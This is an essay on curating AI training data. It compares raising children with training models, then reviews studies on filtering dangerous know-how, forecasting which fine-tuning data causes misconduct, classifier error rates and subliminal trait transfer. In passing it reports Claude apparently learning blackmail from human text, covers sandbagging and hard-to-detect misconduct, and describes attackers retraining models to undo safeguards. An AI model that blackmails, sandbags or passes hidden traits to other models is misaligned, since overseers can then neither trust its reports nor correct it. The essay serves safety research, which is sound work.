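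Children's own bodily reactions help them recognize some wrongs. Newborns cry when they hear other newborns cry, and many psychologists take this as a sign of inborn empathy. Heyes doubts this, because newborns cry even more at recordings of themselves and less at the cries of a six-month-old. She thinks they learn the response by hearing their own crying while they are upset, but both explanations require a learner who can be upset.

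She also describes an experiment in which adults smiled while seeing someone grimace, or grimaced while seeing someone smile. After only 16 such occasions, they tended to smile at other people's grimaces and grimace at their smiles. If children are as easily retrained, a child who often enjoys himself while others suffer could lose the signal that lets him learn from unmarked wrongs.

A language model has no such signal to lose. In a discussion of Viteri's *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes pointed out that a hungry child says "I'm hungry" because she is hungry, whereas a model that only predicts text says it where other people would. If developers gave the model an internal hunger signal, it would learn to ignore the signal because it doesn't help predict what others say. The same should apply to "I'm sorry". The model can learn from novels that snatching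 makes children cry and that decent people mind, but it has only the text to learn from, so a document that leaves out the harm teaches it less than it would teach a child.

Leo also has to see Ben again tomorrow, and a toddler who hits his mother depends on her to feed him. Children therefore have reasons to make up after a quarrel, and they may learn most from their own wrongs by making up. A model fine-tuned to give a driver bad advice has no friendship to mend, and the training just makes bad advice more likely. The belief that children should be free to make mistakes therefore doesn't justify training models on wrongful acts of their own.

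### The lever and the machinery

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the whole plan of raising an AI like a child. His essay *Detached Lever Fallacy*, on the website Read the Sequences, takes its name from a television story in which a captain finds the lever that lets an alien ship pass through asteroids. He pries it off, carries it home, and his own ship can then do the same. Outside television, the lever would need the alien machinery behind it. The argument about children runs like this:

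1. Kind and occasionally strict parents can bring up a kind child because the child has inherited machinery that responds to such treatment.
2. People overlook the machinery, since nearly every child has it, and notice the treatment, which varies.
3. An AI has no such machinery unless its makers supply it.
4. So the same treatment need not make an AI kind.

Yudkowsky argues that an animal that grows thicker fur only in the cold has a more complicated design than one that is always furry, even though the cold seems to produce the fur. He makes a similar point about upbringing: "Try raising a fish as a Mormon." In a later dialogue, he and Alexander return to the fur example, and Yudkowsky applies the argument to AI built with present methods.

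Later evidence counts against one part of the essay. Yudkowsky thought that an AI would plot against its makers over a loss of status only if programmers wrote that response into it, line by line. Claude apparently learned blackmail from human writing, without anyone programming it in, so text can transmit, at least as behaviour, responses that evolution took millions of years to produce in people.

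The main argument still has force, and it matters for curated training data. Suppose a child grew up with almost no contact with wrongdoing and turned out well. Her inherited concern for others might have supplied what her experience did not. A model trained on similarly sheltered data would have no inherited concern to draw on, so the child's success would not show that such data is enough. Similarly, children who hear only a jumble of languages can turn it into a language with a proper grammar, whereas a text predictor is trained to reproduce the jumble.

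Scott Viteri argues the opposite view, that an AI's training data and procedure matter more than its hardware and architecture, provided it is capable enough. Viteri notes that the best way to predict what a chatbot will say about ancient Rome is to read about ancient Rome, not to study the network. Viteri also expects capable minds to converge, because they need much the same concepts and have to cooperate on a large scale. On this view, octopuses that had built computers and a world economy would have fairly human values. Viteri therefore concludes that researchers should think of themselves as parents.

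Byrnes replied by imagining a chess program that wanders around a family home until it finds a board, then plays against itself for ten years. However loving the family is, the program learns only chess. Most children play with other children because they want to, and that desire is not in the training data. Byrnes added that some sociopaths communicate very well, which is evidence against the hope that competence brings good values. Viteri conceded that programmers must decide how an AI learns from its surroundings, but still expected the surroundings to matter more once an AI passes some level of competence.

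Viteri is right about the practical point for a developer who has already chosen the architecture. In *Alignment Pretraining*, changing only the text about AI changed a model's choices a great deal. But training text can have large effects without working as a childhood does, so the result is a reason to choose text carefully, not to choose what would suit a four-year-old.

### What developers can test instead

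Unlike parents, developers can copy a half-trained model, train each copy differently and discard the ones that turn out badly. Heredity and poverty confound nearly every comparison of how children are raised, but developers can experiment as Turing proposed, by trying one child machine and then another. They can even expose a copy to heavy wrongdoing to see what happens. Once they release a model, however, they have less room for error than parents do, because the same training affects every conversation.

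Several ideas from childhood are worth testing in this way:

| Idea | Comparison between copies of a model |
|---|---|
| Simple wrongs should come before complicated ones | The same documents in graded order and in random order |
| A victim's reaction can mark a wrong | Uncondemned wrongs with and without the victim's reaction |
| Wrongs are easier to judge from a settled standpoint | The same wrongs with and without an "I" who is reading about them |
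| Reasons teach more than bare rebukes | The same wrongs followed by an explanation or by "that was wrong" |

The copies would need equal amounts of text, and the tests would have to cover more than refusals. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, point out that model raising leaves open how to check the values it conveys. They propose writing some values down as ranked rules that a program can apply. Their program ranks protecting life above telling the truth, so when an attacker asks where someone is, it favours lying. But it can't determine by itself whether a message is manipulative. Something else must recognise the manipulation first, and strict filtering seemed to weaken that ability in the toxicity experiments.

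Developers also can't use evidence from children to determine how many harmful documents are too many, or whether a model benefits from doing wrong and being corrected. They can't base a training timetable on child development either, because a model that has finished a fifth of its pretraining doesn't correspond to a child of any particular age and may already have read more than a person could in several lifetimes.

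## Deciding what to remove, keep or rewrite in a training corpus

Developers filter training text mainly to withhold dangerous know-how, such as how to grow a pathogen, or to shape a model's character, for instance by making it less cruel. There is fairly strong evidence that filtering withholds know-how, but developers can infer little from it about whether filtering improves character.

### Withholding know-how

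O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep models with 6.9 billion parameters ignorant of biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a technical list, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. A less strict filter sent the flagged midtraining documents to a classifier and removed only 4.96% of the midtraining documents. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

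When the filtered models rated possible answers one at a time, they scored about the same as guessing. On unrelated subjects, they did as well as the unfiltered model. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the missing material, using about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Attackers usually need only a few hundred steps to undo safeguards that developers add after pretraining.

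The filtered models still answered well, however, when the question came with a passage that contained the answer, so an assistant that can search the web might be able to find and use the information that filtering removed.

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). It removed documents that a classifier scored as harmful and replaced them with others, so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same amount of text. Accuracy on questions testing dangerous knowledge was 33.7% without filtering and 30.8% with it. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Tests of harmless abilities showed no significant loss.

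A filter that discards whole documents can remove an article about hydroponic farming because one sentence mentions salmonella. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. On medical text, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. Token filtering also slightly reduced the model's ability in biology. The effect of filtering grew with model size.

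Rathi and Radford then trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model whose medical tokens had been filtered out learned to do this without needing to understand medicine. It refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the others.

This seems to conflict with the experiments in which models trained on less toxic text became worse at recognising toxicity. Rathi and Radford suggest that their model only had to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones, a method that doesn't work for toxicity. A threat such as "I know where your children go to school" contains only words that also appear in harmless training text.

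O'Brien and colleagues offer a related explanation. They suggest that a filter can remove most sources of scientific facts because those facts are precise and come from few documents, while a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be abusive or comply with a harmful request. When they tested models from *Safety Pretraining*, the filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful retraining better than the unfiltered ones. Their explanation is a guess, but it fits both sets of results. Rathi and Radford expect their method to work for character too, but haven't tested it.

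### Predicting which examples cause misconduct

To filter for character, a developer has to know which text damages it. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict this from fine-tuning data before any training, in *Alignment Forecasting*. They had a language model rate how strongly and broadly the data encourages misbehaviour. A simple formula then combines those ratings with how often each kind of misconduct usually appears and how prone the model to be fine-tuned already is to it.

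The method was given pairs of cases, one with misconduct and one without, and ranked the misconduct case as riskier 80% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and leading models that simply made a forecast were right between 48% and 65% of the time.

The researchers next used the forecasts to filter 1,000 conversations from the public UltraChat collection, all of which had already passed OpenAI's content checks. The forecast-based filter removed 244, while an ordinary classifier removed 109. The table shows by how many percentage points fine-tuning raised the rate of bad answers on multiple-choice questions.

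| Model | No filtering | Forecast-based filter | 244 conversations removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

The filter helped all three models, but random deletion helped GPT-4.1 more than the filter did, and the researchers can't explain why. They consider a change of about half a point too small to matter for behaviour, and only Qwen3.5-4B improved by clearly more than that. In long conversations where another model tried to draw out misconduct, GPT-4.1 scored 2.95 without filtering and 2.91 with it on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, a difference that could easily be chance.

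The results were weak partly because these conversations contained little to remove. When the researchers planted 100 flattering, dishonest answers among 900 ordinary conversations, the filter reduced the added misconduct by 26% in one model and 59% in another.

Some wrongs are also hard to detect. An assistant that is *sandbagging* deliberately does worse than it could, and its answer can look just like an honest poor answer. In a separate test, a classifier found only 2% of the sandbagging examples on its own and 21% with the help of the forecasts.

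These results all concern enacted wrongdoing, because the assistant itself gave the bad answers. They don't show what happens when a developer removes novels and news reports from pretraining. In pretraining, the largest improvement in character so far came from adding stories of well-behaved AIs, though removing most text about AI also helped.

### What a small error rate removes

Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 documents and 1% of them are harmful. A classifier catches 94% of the harmful documents and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

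1. There are 10,000 harmful documents, and the classifier removes 9,400 of them.
2. There are 990,000 harmless documents, and it removes 19,800 of them.
3. It removes 29,200 documents in total, and about two thirds of them are harmless.

Researchers often grade classifiers by *F1*, which combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flags that are correct. A perfect score is 1. This classifier would score about 0.96 on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless documents. It scores 0.48 on the invented corpus because harmless documents far outnumber harmful ones there.

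Test scores can mislead in other ways. Chen, Tucker and colleagues' most accurate classifier scored 0.96 on documents written by language models, and one that used less compute scored 0.94. When they added the more accurate classifier as a second step after the other, the model trained on the filtered data had slightly more knowledge of weapons than the one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the test documents.

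The topics of the 19,800 harmless documents also matter. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes web pages that promote harm from pages that discuss it, such as a history of riots or advice on preventing suicide. Pages that promote harm made up 2.1 to 4.1% of the collections examined, and pages that discuss it 3.4 to 10.6%. Most of the pages its classifier mistakenly flagged only reported wrongdoing.

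To continue the invented example, suppose that 50,000 of the harmless documents report, explain or condemn wrongdoing, and that the classifier flags 10,000 of them, about half of its 19,800 false alarms. The filter then removes 20% of these documents but only about 1% of the other harmless ones. A developer who looked only at the overall 2% error rate would miss this difference.

A filter that removes harmful text may also remove warnings about it, and how much that matters depends on the filter's purpose. If the filter is meant to keep a model ignorant of pathogens, losing some warnings about them may be acceptable, and may even help, since a model can work out from a warning how to cause the harm. But if it is meant to give the model good character, it may be discarding the text that would have taught the model what is wrong.

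Filters can also remove text about particular groups of people. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, examined web sentences that at least one of four pretraining filters had flagged. Among these sentences, a list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. A model may be worse at recognising wrongs against people who seldom appear in its training data.

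Two students reviewed a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. This is weaker evidence against the filters than it seems, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed.

### Four documents and five options

A developer can remove a document, keep it, tag it with a warning, rewrite it, or keep it and add good examples to balance it. The document might be a recipe for a weapon, a forum thread in which several people torment a stranger, a novel about a man who betrays his friend, or a court judgment in a murder case.

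| Option | Weapon recipe | Cruel forum thread | Novel about betrayal | Court judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | The model can't recite it from memory | The model is less abusive but may recognise abuse less well | The friend's side of the story goes too | A verdict with reasons goes too |
| Keep | Anyone who gets past the model's refusals can have it | The model practises the bullies' lines | The model reads the traitor's excuses and what they cost | The model reads the reasons and how the killer did it |
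| Tag | The model still learns the steps | The model can learn which lines are abusive | A single tag suits few characters | The verdict is already a kind of tag |
| Rewrite | If the facts survive, so does the recipe | An added reply can explain the harm, but the abuse may become unrealistically mild | A summary with a moral loses the slow deception | Careful reasons may shrink to a slogan |
| Balance | Kind examples don't make the recipe less usable | Decent threads show how else to treat a stranger | Stories of loyalty show the alternative | Accounts of quarrels that people settled show the alternative |

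The developer should remove the recipe. Chen, Tucker and colleagues point out that a model trained on tagged text still learns its contents, and that a user might extract them with a clever prompt. It is uncertain whether a capable model could work out the recipe from the chemistry text that is kept.

The thread is the hardest case. Training on some 4chan text helped a small model, but only after further correction, and nobody knows the right amount for a large model. It seems reasonable to remove most such threads, tag the rest, and keep the tagged ones out of the last stage of pretraining, where other bad examples did lasting damage.

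The novel about betrayal should stay in the corpus uncut. It shows why the friend trusted the traitor and what the betrayal did to him, which a list of rules can't do nearly as well. This argument rests only on what the novel contains, because no experiment has compared models trained with and without such novels. If the traitor is an AI, there is more reason to add stories in which AIs stay loyal.

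The judgment should stay too, perhaps without the names of the victim's family. If it describes how the killer prepared a poison, a developer could remove that description and leave the court's reasons. Rathi and Radford tested their method on a whole subject, though, so it may work less well on scattered passages. A model that treated every verdict as correct would also learn the wrong lesson from some cases, such as those in which courts ordered people who had escaped slavery to go back to their owners.

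The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes removing near-duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data from the training corpus. It leaves filters tailored to individual harms for future work.

### Traits that the text never mentions

Using a model to rewrite text risks *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from text that another model wrote, even though the text has no visible connection with the trait. No reader could spot this problem by checking the rewritten text.

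*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the original experiment. Researchers told a model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They deleted anything that hinted at owls and fine-tuned a copy of the model on the numbers. The copy chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misalignment could pass from model to model in the same way.

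Gisler and colleagues tried paraphrases, which are closer to what a developer produces when rewriting a corpus. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love dolphins and had it paraphrase insulting sentences about dolphins. Another model discarded any paraphrase that softened the insult. A copy of GPT-4.1 nano fine-tuned on the remaining paraphrases still chose dolphins 18 points more often than a copy fine-tuned on paraphrases from a model with no such preference. If character transfers the same way, a badly behaved model could pass on some of its character even when it writes faultless condemnations of cruelty. That is a big assumption, since the researchers tested only preferences for animals and found a strong effect for just two of the five animals.

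Developers could try to trace a trait to the examples that caused it. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* by estimating how much each example contributed to a trait and removing those that contributed most. In one model, this worked well against a preference for dogs and less well against one for elephants. In another model, it did almost nothing against most preferences. A better method compares the model that wrote the data with versions that have other preferences, and masks the few tokens on which they differ. But a developer who doesn't know which trait to look for can't easily build those versions.

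There is good reason to doubt that the danger is general. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole network. It appeared only with *LoRA*, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original connection strengths unchanged. The effect also depended on context. One model named the wolf as its favourite animal 50% of the time when the opening instruction matched the one in training, but only 13% of the time without that instruction. Pretraining adjusts the whole network, so it may be much safer than the first experiments suggested.

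Later work found the effect in more kinds of data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in all eight new fine-tuning tasks tried and describes a method that can prevent it. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that traits passed through the scores a judging model gave to another model's answers. This transfer did not appear when the judge was a different model.

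The risk therefore seems greatest when a developer uses a model to write or grade the training data for a copy of that model. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote each text and testing that model for bad traits. This is easier than looking for the traits in the text.

### What to measure before and after post-training

A developer who tests only the base model may get the wrong answer. In *No Safe Dose*, the study of image generators, fine-tuning on nothing but safe pictures made every generator less safe, including those trained on filtered pictures. In *Alignment Pretraining*, post-training even reversed the order of two models. Testing only the finished model isn't enough either, because post-training may hide a difference that returns after someone retrains the model. The same measurements should come before and after:

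1. **Recognition.** Give the model short stories without morally loaded words, and ask what matters in them and why.
2. **Conduct.** Give it tasks in which cheating or deceiving someone would pay, as well as questions about what it would do.
3. **Know-how.** Ask dangerous questions with and without a helpful document, and again after an attempt to retrain the model.
4. **Excessive caution.** Count how often it refuses harmless requests about subjects such as abuse or war crimes.
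5. **Neighbouring knowledge.** Check subjects close to the removed material, such as ordinary biology.

A base model may not follow instructions well, so for some of these the developer will have to compare the probabilities it gives to different answers. Multiple-choice scores can also overstate what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on a standard test of dangerous biology, where guessing would score 25%. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

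Every model trained on a filtered corpus needs to be compared with one trained on the same corpus after an equal amount of text was removed at random. Without that control, Chen, Lee and colleagues might have attributed the whole improvement in GPT-4.1 to their choice of conversations. Training each kind of model more than once would show how much of the difference between them is due to chance.

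*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments on pretraining data, like these comparisons, as expensive, error-prone and slow to give results, so developers will have to try most choices on small models and confirm only a few on large ones. Checking the filter itself is much cheaper, since one person could read a few hundred discarded documents in a day and count how many were court judgments, news reports or novels.
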